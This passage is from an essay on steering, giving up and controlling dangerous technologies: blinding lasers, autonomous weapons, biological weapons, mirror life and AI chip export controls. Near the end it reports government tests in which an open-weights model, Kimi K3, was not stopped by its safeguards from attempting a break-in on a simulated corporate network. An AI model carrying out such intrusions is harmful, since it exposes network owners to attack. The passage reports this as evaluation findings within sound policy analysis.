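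A tool that finds flaws in software is harder to steer, because the same list of flaws shows the owner what to repair and an intruder where to get in. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which attackers could find 10 by hand. A new tool finds them all, and the owner repairs 950 before attackers get the tool. Attackers can now find the remaining 50, so they have more ways in than before. If the owner had repaired 995, attackers would have had only 5. The outcome depends at least as much on how fast the owner repairs flaws as on finding them, which is a reason to fund tools that write, test and distribute repairs.

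Encryption is a cleaner case because stronger encryption doesn't help anyone build the quantum computers that threaten it. Sandberg expects these computers to break nearly all current encryption once they are powerful enough, and cites the work on replacements that can withstand them as a clear example of developing protection before the threat arrives.

Missile defence may give a rival a reason to build more missiles, even though it seems purely protective. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles and expects 20 to survive a surprise attack. The threat of retaliation with those 20 deters its enemy. If the enemy then builds interceptors that can stop 15, only 5 will get through. To get 20 through again, the country needs 35 survivors, which at the same survival rate means 175 missiles, 75 more than it has.

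China has made a complaint of this kind. *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2020) quotes a 2019 Chinese defence white paper that lists missile defence among the American build-ups that "undermined global strategic stability". The white paper also calls for more military modernisation. A defence ministry has its own reasons to describe a threat, so the white paper is better evidence that China objects to the American build-ups than that they caused its own.

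Klare would sort military technologies by what they might strike. He gives priority to agreements against cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and against swarms of autonomous weapons that hunt missile submarines, since either could make a country fear it was about to lose its nuclear forces. Sorting by target avoids deciding whether a drone or software is defensive in itself.

### Can anyone sort technologies in advance?

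Critics can object that dual use and the Collingridge dilemma together make it impossible to sort technologies early enough. Sandberg gives some of the best evidence for this objection. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber.

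Supporters of steering reply that it needs only a relative judgement. A funder needs to know whether one vaccine platform is less useful to attackers than another, not whether vaccine platforms are good for the world. Sandberg thinks people who disagree about a technology's overall effects often agree about what would make it safer. He also thinks foresight is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature, as the power of nuclear weapons follows from the energy in nuclear reactions, or when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly.

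This answers the objection for vaccines but is a weaker answer for flaw finding, where the advantage depends on who acts faster, and for missile defence, where it depends on what the rival fears. Sandberg himself considers general-purpose technologies poor candidates because their effects are hard to predict.

The principle of differential technology development has led people to opposite conclusions about AI. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to come early as a protection against other dangers. Sandberg reports that researchers who work on AI alignment want safety methods to advance faster than capabilities. Both arguments concern the order in which technologies should advance, but they differ over which danger should worry people most, and the principle doesn't determine which danger that is.

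### The ban on blinding lasers

States have sometimes restricted a use before it became common. On 13 October 1995, they adopted a protocol against laser weapons meant to blind people, which took effect on 30 July 1998. The protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The International Committee of the Red Cross said at the time that this was the first time since 1868, when states outlawed exploding bullets, that they had banned a weapon of military interest before it was used in battle.

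The protocol did not restrict other laser technology, so armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Sandberg reports broad support for the protocol and little apparent interest in blinding weapons since. However, developers have built devices that dazzle people or blind sensors, and these may partly get around the ban.

### The autonomous weapons talks

States have also discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the same convention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes these as systems that, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. After more than a decade of talks, there are still no binding rules on them.

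The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on general principles for autonomous weapons in 2019, including human responsibility for their use. In 2021 Russia, the United States and others blocked an attempt to go further, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, and the matter went back to a group of government experts. The experts met for 30 days in all from 2024 to 2026. They adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains an agreed description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk.

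The experts' draft of December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), would bar states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law, the law that protects civilians and others in war. Autonomous weapons that could be used in compliance with it would stay legal, as the experts were never trying to abolish autonomy in weapons.

Critics wanted stricter limits. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC judged a late draft good enough to begin negotiations but regretted that it did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Drafters had also removed a rule confining the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon that has learned to treat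 the bus as a target may strike it after the soldiers have gone. Austria complained at the September meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

At the same meeting, Russia said it saw "big advantages" in the weapons and no convincing argument for new restrictions. The United States praised the report and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. In October, 163 states at the UN General Assembly supported a call for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

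The convention's review conference opened on 16 November and ended early on the 21st. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could block it. Instead, the experts will spend two years turning an agreed text into an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes campaigners who called the mandate "watered-down". The experts have more to work with than they did in 2021, but no state has to stop building autonomous weapons in the meantime.

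### Why the laser ban succeeded and the talks stalled

The consensus rule lets any state veto a proposal but doesn't give it a reason to do so. Both efforts took place under the same convention, so the rule can't explain the difference between them.

Military demand explains more. Armies had little interest in blinding lasers and lost little by giving them up. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard lists the advantages they would lose by giving up autonomous weapons. A drone that picks its own targets can keep fighting after losing its operator's signal. It can also make up for a shortage of soldiers, and if it is cheap enough, losing it matters little.

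The timing also differs, because states banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle, whereas the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already in use and spreading fast. Nobody outside the armed forces knows how widely they are used. Blanchard writes that they cause casualties daily in Ukraine, while the activists WFTV cites say they have been used in selected instances but not widely rolled out. Public information often doesn't show whether a person approved a particular strike.

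A third difference is that autonomous weapons are harder to define, though this probably matters less than diplomats have suggested. A weapon built to blind people has an obvious purpose, while autonomy can be a software function that the operator of an ordinary drone switches on. Earlier in 2026 Blanchard named the lack of an agreed definition as one sign of the impasse. The experts agreed on a description in September, but the binding mandate still failed in November, which suggests that demand for the weapons was the larger obstacle.

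Blanchard also blames "ban or bust" thinking, which makes delegates overlook partial measures such as political declarations. The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks and warships is one possible middle course, because armed forces would keep much of the military benefit. Even while at war, Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or would accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

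### Rivalry and the cost of steering

A country with an armed rival should find steering a technology easier than slowing it, because a safer version need not take longer to develop. Even if a government knew its rival would refuse to follow, it would still adopt encryption that resists quantum computers and want locks on its own warheads, since both make it safer whatever the rival does. But it would hesitate to give up drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio link. Rivalry is therefore a much smaller obstacle to steering that adds protection than to steering that gives up a useful weapon.

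Safety work slows capability work when both need the same people. If a laboratory progresses in proportion to its staff and moves a tenth of them from capability to safety, it falls about five weeks further behind its old schedule each year. That is close to the minimum delay Anthropic announced for its next model. The loss is smaller if the safety work also makes the product more reliable, as some of it surely does.

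Sandberg expects differential technology development to fail where rivals believe one side's gain is the other's loss. Many officials see AI this way. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, write that Washington and Beijing both recognise the risks of advanced AI, but each worries that restraint would give the other an advantage. Even a measure that doesn't reduce a country's lead can provoke a response from its rivals, as missile defence may have done.

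Rivalry also affects who pays for research. Stirling points out that the military is the largest area of public spending on research and innovation, in Britain and worldwide, while work on less violent ways to resolve conflicts gets relatively little. The more a government fears its rival, the more of its research money is likely to go to designs useful in war. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought its technology forward by at least a decade, but both were products of an arms race and took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. In the most dramatic examples of governments changing a technology's timing, then, rivalry determined the direction. Solar power, a more peaceful example, needed decades of support.

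Military funding sometimes supports protective technologies. America's National Security Agency has worked on encryption that resists quantum computers, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA has funded ways to control and reverse gene editing. Armed forces have good reason to pay for defences they expect to need, but less reason to pay for limits on their own weapons, as the slow adoption of the warhead locks suggests. Work on such limits therefore depends more on civilian agencies and private donors.

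## Disembarking: giving up a technology, alone or together

Disembarking goes further than accepting a lock on a warhead, which leaves the general with the weapon. A government can decide never to build a technology, abandon one it has already developed, or keep it and decline to use it.

Never building a weapon leaves a state with the least to build on later, because nobody has the designs or the experience. A state that abandons a finished weapon still has engineers who remember how they made it, and perhaps the materials too, so it could rebuild the weapon much faster than it did the first time. Keeping a weapon but declining to use it is the easiest decision to reverse. The main armies in Europe held large stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War but did not use them against each other in battle. They held back partly because each knew that the enemy had gas too, so this kind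 of restraint may depend on everyone keeping the weapon.

When states give up a technology together, each relies on the others to keep their promises. Suppose ten states agree not to build a weapon, and each has a 95% chance of keeping its promise for a decade. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about 60%. The decisions probably aren't independent, since a state that suspects another of breaking its promise has more reason to break its own.

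### Bill Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known modern case for giving up whole lines of research. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species.

Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, so few people can make them. Joy thought the new technologies would require little more than knowledge and that their products might copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident could do almost unlimited harm. He rejected defensive shields, partly because a shield able to stop self-copying machines would itself be dangerous. He instead proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by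 limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections, and an ethical oath for scientists. His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons.

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future (2000)*, an early reply, called relinquishment unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring people who had studied the subject for years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had first alarmed Joy during a conversation in a hotel bar, gave a more useful answer. He argued that giving up such broad fields would sacrifice cures for disease, require a totalitarian state to enforce, and drive the work underground to the least responsible people. But he accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as giving up machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use information technology, replied that Joy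 had left society out of his forecast. Public resistance, for example, had already slowed the spread of genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable.

Kurzweil's objection is stronger against a ban on all genetic engineering than against Joy's own precedent, since the United States gave up biological weapons without giving up microbiology. The two men disagreed less than their essays suggest. It is harder to know whether a decision to give up even a narrower technology can last under competition.

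### The selection argument

The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out the best argument that a technology can't be given up in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*. Historians of technology often object to determinism, the idea that technology drives social change along a fixed course, because people choose what to build and how to use it. Dafoe accepted this but argued that military and economic competition then selects among their choices. He restated the argument to 80,000 Hours in February 2025, saying that technology may only open a door, but "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

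The argument depends on several premises: societies compete, losing has serious consequences, a technology gives its users a large advantage in that competition, at least one society adopts it, and the advantage appears soon enough to matter. If these all hold, a society that rejects the technology will be conquered, fall behind as its rivals grow richer, or come under pressure to copy them. In the long run, most surviving societies will have the technology, whatever their original values.

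Dafoe meant this mainly as an account of large societies over long periods. It is a much weaker guide to whether one country can do without one weapon for 30 years, and each of its premises can fail.

Competition varies in strength. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, find that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more evenly among states, because leaders want to avoid attack or coercion. A country with an ocean around it, or a powerful ally, is under less pressure. Nuclear weapons also reduce the pressure, because a country that has them can fall behind in other weapons and still be very hard to conquer. The Amish can reject many modern machines without risking invasion because the American state protects them.

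The larger the advantage a technology gives a rival, the less time a society can go without it. If two countries start with equal economies and the technology makes one grow a percentage point a year faster, that country's economy will be about 10% larger after a decade and twice as large after about 70 years. If the difference is ten percentage points, it will be twice as large in just over seven years. The country without the technology has time to change its mind or negotiate in the first case, but in the second it has to decide almost at once, perhaps before it knows how large the advantage is.

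A society can also fall behind without being destroyed. A 2015 essay in Slate argued that a society rejecting a technology usually "has, in fact, chosen to slide down the league tables", and suggested Europe as a possible example. Europe has survived, and its voters may think a lower place is worth accepting for something they value.

Pressure also doesn't guarantee that a society will copy its rivals. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan modernised its state while Qing China failed to. China's failure is still consistent with Dafoe's argument, because he expects societies that fail to copy to lose, and China lost wars to Britain, France and then Japan.

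The selection argument assumes that somebody adopts the technology. This assumption matters most when everyone gives the technology up together, because competition cannot reward anyone for using something nobody has. The argument is therefore mainly a case against giving it up alone. It counts against giving it up together only if somebody will cheat and gain a usable advantage before the others can respond.

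### Maas's list of untaken paths

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance and technology law, has looked for cases where people held back from a technology anyway. His preliminary list had about 160 candidates, many of which he said needed much more investigation. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his Verfassungsblog essay on the project, gives many examples. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust". States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

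Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that exist are easier to remember than weapons nobody built. Some decisions not to build a weapon must also have left no public record.

One objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they cost too much or didn't work. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Teller's bomb would have added little for a country that could already destroy any city. The Verfassungsblog essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers seeing petrol engines as more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. Such cases show that people don't pursue every idea, but not that anyone will give up a technology they want.

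Maas concedes that cost and doubts about feasibility explain some of the cases, but he thinks critics can take this too far. If they declare every abandoned technology useless after the fact, no case could count against them. A fairer test is whether decision-makers at the time thought the technology would work, could afford it, and expected it to give them an advantage. Far fewer cases would pass. The abandoned nuclear programmes are the strongest of these, since few governments think nuclear weapons useless, but several of those states had an American security guarantee backed by nuclear weapons or came under heavy American pressure.

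### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Maas's list includes a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. Commanders used them very effectively in the civil wars of the following decades. After the Tokugawa family won those wars, it restricted gun-making to a few places under official control, and the sword regained its prestige. In Perrin's telling, a warrior class gave up an effective weapon because it disliked how the weapon changed fighting.

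Historians have since refuted much of this account. There was no general ban, and domains kept guns in their armouries while samurai continued to study gunnery. David Howell's work on the social life of firearms in the period describes villagers who used guns to scare boar and deer away from their crops, and in some places farmers had more guns than the samurai did. The shoguns licensed and counted guns, which is closer to diffusion control than to disembarking. Demand also fell because the wars had stopped. After the government put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries.

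In *No True Scotland*, an essay in his newsletter criticalmaas, Maas argues that scholars shouldn't dismiss a case just because it is premodern. That seems right, but the Japanese case has a different problem. Japan kept the gun but stopped improving it while Europeans continued, and for a long time this did it little harm. Then in 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government began copying Western armies and industry.

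This supports Dafoe over the long run. It also shows that the long run can take a long time to arrive when a country is surrounded by sea and has no strong enemy nearby. Steamships could cross that sea in weeks, and few countries today have comparable protection.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which it had worked on since 1943, and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970, and the military had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

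Nixon had both military and political reasons for giving up biological weapons. Officials doubted that the weapons were much use in war, since they act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them. American nuclear weapons could already deter a biological attack. Biological weapons might also give poorer states a cheap means of mass killing, and the United States had little to gain by demonstrating how to make them. Nixon also faced political pressure. In 1968 about 6,000 sheep had died in Utah near an army test site for nerve gas, and critics were attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. He could answer some of that criticism by giving up weapons his advisers thought the country could do without.

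The United States gave up germ weapons despite evidence that they could be effective. Its field tests in the 1960s had suggested that germs released from aircraft could infect people over very large areas, and the Soviet government wanted more weapons of the same kind.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and signed it, but secretly expanded its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug producer but worked on weapons such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

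Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Leading biologists had their own motive, because Soviet genetics was far behind the West and military money could help it catch up.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

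The collective exit failed badly because one of the two most important parties violated the treaty from the beginning. The American exit survived, although the selection argument suggests it would not. For about 20 years, a rival had a weapon that the United States had given up, but did not conquer the United States or force it to build the weapon again. American ignorance explains only part of this, because Washington publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980 and formally accused Moscow of violating the treaty in 1984. It spent more on defence against biological attack but did not resume making the weapons. A secret arsenal is also a poor tool of coercion, because its owner can't threaten anyone with it without admitting that it exists.

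### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It completed six bombs and part of a seventh. Its white minority government was internationally isolated and feared Soviet influence in southern Africa and the Cuban troops in Angola.

F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and soon ordered the programme to end. Technicians dismantled the bombs, and South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk told the public about the bombs only in March 1993. International inspectors then examined the sites and records and found no sign that South Africa had kept any weapons.

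De Klerk said that the threat had gone. The Cubans had agreed in 1988 to leave Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the bombs had become an obstacle to better relations with other countries. Many observers suspect that his government also didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to the black majority government that was likely to follow. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends much on a belief in disarmament. No neighbour was competing with South Africa for nuclear weapons, so the premise of strong competition did not hold even before it disarmed.

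When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia, its neighbor and rival, and received assurances about its borders from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Moscow had always controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine did not give up a working deterrent, and nobody can say whether Ukraine could have turned the warheads into one. Other governments may still conclude that written assurances are a poor substitute for nuclear weapons.

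### Mirror life

Biologists are now trying to give up mirror bacteria before anyone has built one. Many molecules of life can exist in left- and right-handed forms, but living things mostly use only one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria recognise their targets largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. If they did fail, and the bacterium found enough food, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

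On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to attempts to create a mirror bacterium, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. They supported the call with a 299-page technical report. Some of them were giving up their own work. Adamala and Glass recall in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018, and they now want such work to stop unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable.

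The scientists estimated in 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they also believed nobody was actively trying to make one. But in March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", since laboratories have already built several of the components, according to BBC Science Focus.

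According to ECOticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

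The firmest step so far is a policy dated 20 July 2026, in which the United States Government (2026) barred federal money for the riskiest biological research, which it said nobody should do "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes a footnote that extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. Privately funded laboratories could still do the research. The administration wants a law to manage the risks of private research, but Congress would have to pass it, and as of September no government had banned mirror life research by law.

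Scientists disagree about which work to restrict. Mirror molecules last longer in the body and could make good drugs, and almost nobody proposes to ban them. A mirror ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, is a harder case. It would let researchers produce mirror proteins cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The danger is also uncertain. British scientific advisers have noted that a mirror bacterium's shape could help it evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting cells, according to the Kazakh news site kz24.news.

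Mirror life is an easy case for the selection argument because no country would fall behind by staying out. An army that released it could not protect its own population, and companies can pursue mirror-molecule drugs without making a living mirror cell. The threat comes from a curious scientist or someone who wants mass death, so every capable laboratory has to stay out. As the parts get cheaper, more laboratories will become capable, making it less likely that all of them comply.

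### What made exit last

States kept to a decision to give up a technology when they could do without it even if others kept it. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and South Africa no longer had an enemy who made a bomb seem necessary, so neither depended on a rival's good faith. A government considering giving up a technology can therefore ask what will protect it if the other side cheats. If it has only the other side's promise, its position is similar to Ukraine's.

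Governments also made an exit harder to reverse by dismantling the organisations behind the technology. Nixon converted part of Fort Detrick, the centre of the American biological weapons programme, to cancer research. South Africa closed the plant that had enriched uranium for its bombs and destroyed the designs, though it kept the enriched uranium under international inspection. The Soviet Union, by contrast, promised to give up biological weapons while creating a large new organisation whose staff depended on making them. Secret programmes can become entrenched, in Collingridge's sense, just as power stations can.

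These technologies were also easier to give up because little else had to be given up with them. Americans kept their vaccines, South Africans kept their nuclear power station, and biologists can keep mirror molecules. Few people stood to lose their livelihoods, and most of those who did were government employees whom the state could move to other work.

AI in general fits this pattern badly. The Verfassungsblog essay lists features that seem to have helped states hold back alone, such as a long and uncertain path to a working product, no profit along the way, control by a single institution and public dislike. Maas judged in 2022 that these were absent or weaker for AI. Since then, developers have earned a great deal of money from each generation of models, which further weakens the case for giving up AI as a whole. It is easier to imagine a country giving up only some kinds of AI, such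 as systems that design and train their successors without human control. That country could keep nearly all of AI's current uses, but it would still need some protection against a rival that built such systems. Nuclear weapons would deter an invasion but would not prevent the rival from pulling ahead in everything else.

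## Controlling diffusion, and how it differs from slowing

A country that considers a technology too important to give up can build it and try to keep it from its rivals. The United States has taken this approach to AI. It has refused to slow its own developers but has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. In November 2026, it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

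Slowing delays when a capability first exists anywhere, while diffusion control changes who has it and how soon after. If the leader reaches a capability at time *T* and a follower gets it after a delay *d*, the follower has it at *T* + *d*. Slowing raises *T*, whereas diffusion control raises *d* and may do so for some followers but not others.

Suppose an American company expects to finish a model in January 2027 that can break into most corporate networks, and a Chinese company will match it eight months later, in September. If the American company takes six months longer, it finishes in July 2027, and the Chinese company matches it in March 2028, provided it still needs eight months. If export controls instead slow the Chinese company by six months, it also matches the model in March 2028, but the American company still finishes in January 2027. People who worry only about the Chinese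 company should be indifferent between the two policies, while export controls do nothing for people who worry about an accident in the American laboratory. Assuming that the gap stays at eight months favors slowing, since a Chinese company doing its own research may keep going while the American company waits.

A policy can slow the frontier, limit who gets the technology, do both or do neither. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 held back certain experiments, but anyone could still use the methods already published. In the 1990s American engineers kept improving satellite navigation, while the Pentagon gave civilians a deliberately inaccurate GPS signal. By 1996 the five main nuclear powers had stopped test explosions, so their designers could no longer confirm that radically new warheads worked. The test ban treaty they signed that year was also meant to keep newcomers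 from testing, and an untested first bomb is harder to trust. Anthropic did neither in 2026. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks on cryptographic methods. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other works on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company published both and continued its research.

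| | Leaves access open | Limits who gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Doesn't slow the frontier** | Anthropic's published attacks, July 2026 | Degraded civilian GPS signal, 1990s |
| **Slows the frontier** | Pause on recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | End of test explosions by the five main nuclear powers, 1996 |

### Rivals, criminals and users at home

People use the word "diffusion" both for spread that governments want to encourage and for spread they want to limit. The Biden administration put it in the title of a rule that limited where AI chips could go. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* uses it for the integration of AI into companies, defence systems and public administration, which it treats as a source of national advantage. This second process is adoption, which a government can promote at home while restricting spread abroad.

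Spread to a rival state also differs from spread to criminals or terrorists. A rival that wants to train frontier models needs chips in very large numbers and has spies, engineers and years in which to get them, whereas a criminal needs one working copy of a capable model and somewhere to run it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights, so anyone can download it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that British and American government testers tried it on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the break-in, and it succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten.

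Export controls on chips do little to stop a criminal who has downloaded such a model. Better security on the networks that criminals might attack helps more, since the AI-run attacks seen so far mostly used familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software.

A control aimed at one group can easily affect others. When Washington required licences for foreign access to Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Sales to friendly countries also carry risks, including theft of intellectual property and misuse by authoritarian governments (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

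### What leaks, and how fast

Finished goods get past controls a few at a time. Someone has to buy, ship and install each AI chip, so smuggling in 1,000 chips adds only 1,000. The total can still be large. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical "fingerprints" in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The fingerprints suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the company is not allowed to sell to China, but they don't show whether the developers smuggled the chips in or used them in another country.

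Machines and parts leak less often, because there are fewer of them and their makers tend to know their customers. Each leak matters more, though, because a chipmaking machine keeps producing chips. Its owner may need spare parts and visiting engineers for years, which gives the supplier some influence after the sale. In their University of Maryland study, *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) see the best prospects for control at such chokepoints, where a few suppliers provide something every producer needs.

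Written knowledge is very easy to copy, and nobody can take it back. It can also spread without a leak, because other people can work it out for themselves. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the few Americans who knew about the bomb, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, argued that scientists everywhere understood the basic physics and that the secret would not last.

Practical skill usually spreads more slowly than written information because much of what engineers know about getting a machine to work is hard to write down. Others learn it by working beside them or by making the same mistakes. A government can stop a shipment of parts at a port but has few ways to stop an experienced engineer from changing jobs.

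Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes an enormous amount of computing, but a thief only has to copy a file. If customs officers stop 95% of 100,000 smuggled chips, the smugglers get 5,000. If a company's defences have a 95% chance of stopping each attempt to steal its weights, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds and the thief gets the whole model.

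According to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below the third of five levels on a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Companies at that level can withstand ordinary attackers but not espionage by foreign states. A rival that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it, so chip controls limit how much the rival could use the model.

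Remote access means renting chips in someone else's data centre or using a model over the internet. The supplier can cut it off at once because the customer never holds the chips or the model's weights. But barred users can still get access through front companies and false identities, and customers keep whatever they made before being cut off. For example, a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia for three months can take home the model it trained there.

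### Four strategies of trade control

Gallagher and colleagues group US attempts to control dangerous technologies since 1945 into four strategies. One is unilateral access denial, in which a country tries on its own to keep a technology from everyone else. A 1946 US law automatically classified all information about making nuclear weapons, shutting out even Britain and Canada, which had helped build the first ones. American leaders believed they could corner the world's uranium and that Soviet engineers were too backward to build a bomb soon. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. Gallagher and colleagues also count some sabotage as unilateral denial, such as Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges.

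In an "allies versus adversaries" approach, friendly countries share technology with each other and withhold it from an opposing group. Withholding it becomes harder as more allies learn to make the technology themselves, because they may weigh the lost sales differently.

The suppliers-against-seekers strategy unites the countries that have a technology, including enemies, against those that want it, including friends. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using materials and technology it had acquired for civilian purposes. The United States, the Soviet Union and five other countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate what they would sell. Such a group can work as long as its members agree, but the countries it refuses resent it and have a reason to develop their own supply.

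Cooperative management mostly governs how countries use a technology, and inspectors check that they follow the rules. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check their whole nuclear programme. In return, they get help with nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear-armed states will eventually disarm. The treaty is meant to make countries want the weapons less, whereas the other strategies are meant to make them harder to get.

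Gallagher and colleagues conclude that denial is "a stopgap solution at best", while cooperative arrangements have been weaker than many people wanted but have lasted longer. A stopgap can still be worth having if somebody uses the time. More troublingly, they say the denial strategies can conflict. A government that treats China as an adversary will struggle to recruit it as a fellow supplier. China now has frontier technology of its own to withhold, and in July 2026 Jamison's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* cited reports that Beijing was considering tighter limits on exports of its most advanced models. Both governments might prefer to keep such models from criminals, but American chip controls give Beijing little reason to cooperate.

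In June 2023 the study argued that the most powerful governments and companies would regard controls on AI as neither feasible nor desirable. That view was reasonable for software, but it has held up poorly for chips, which the US government had begun to control in October 2022.

### CoCom and the nuclear suppliers

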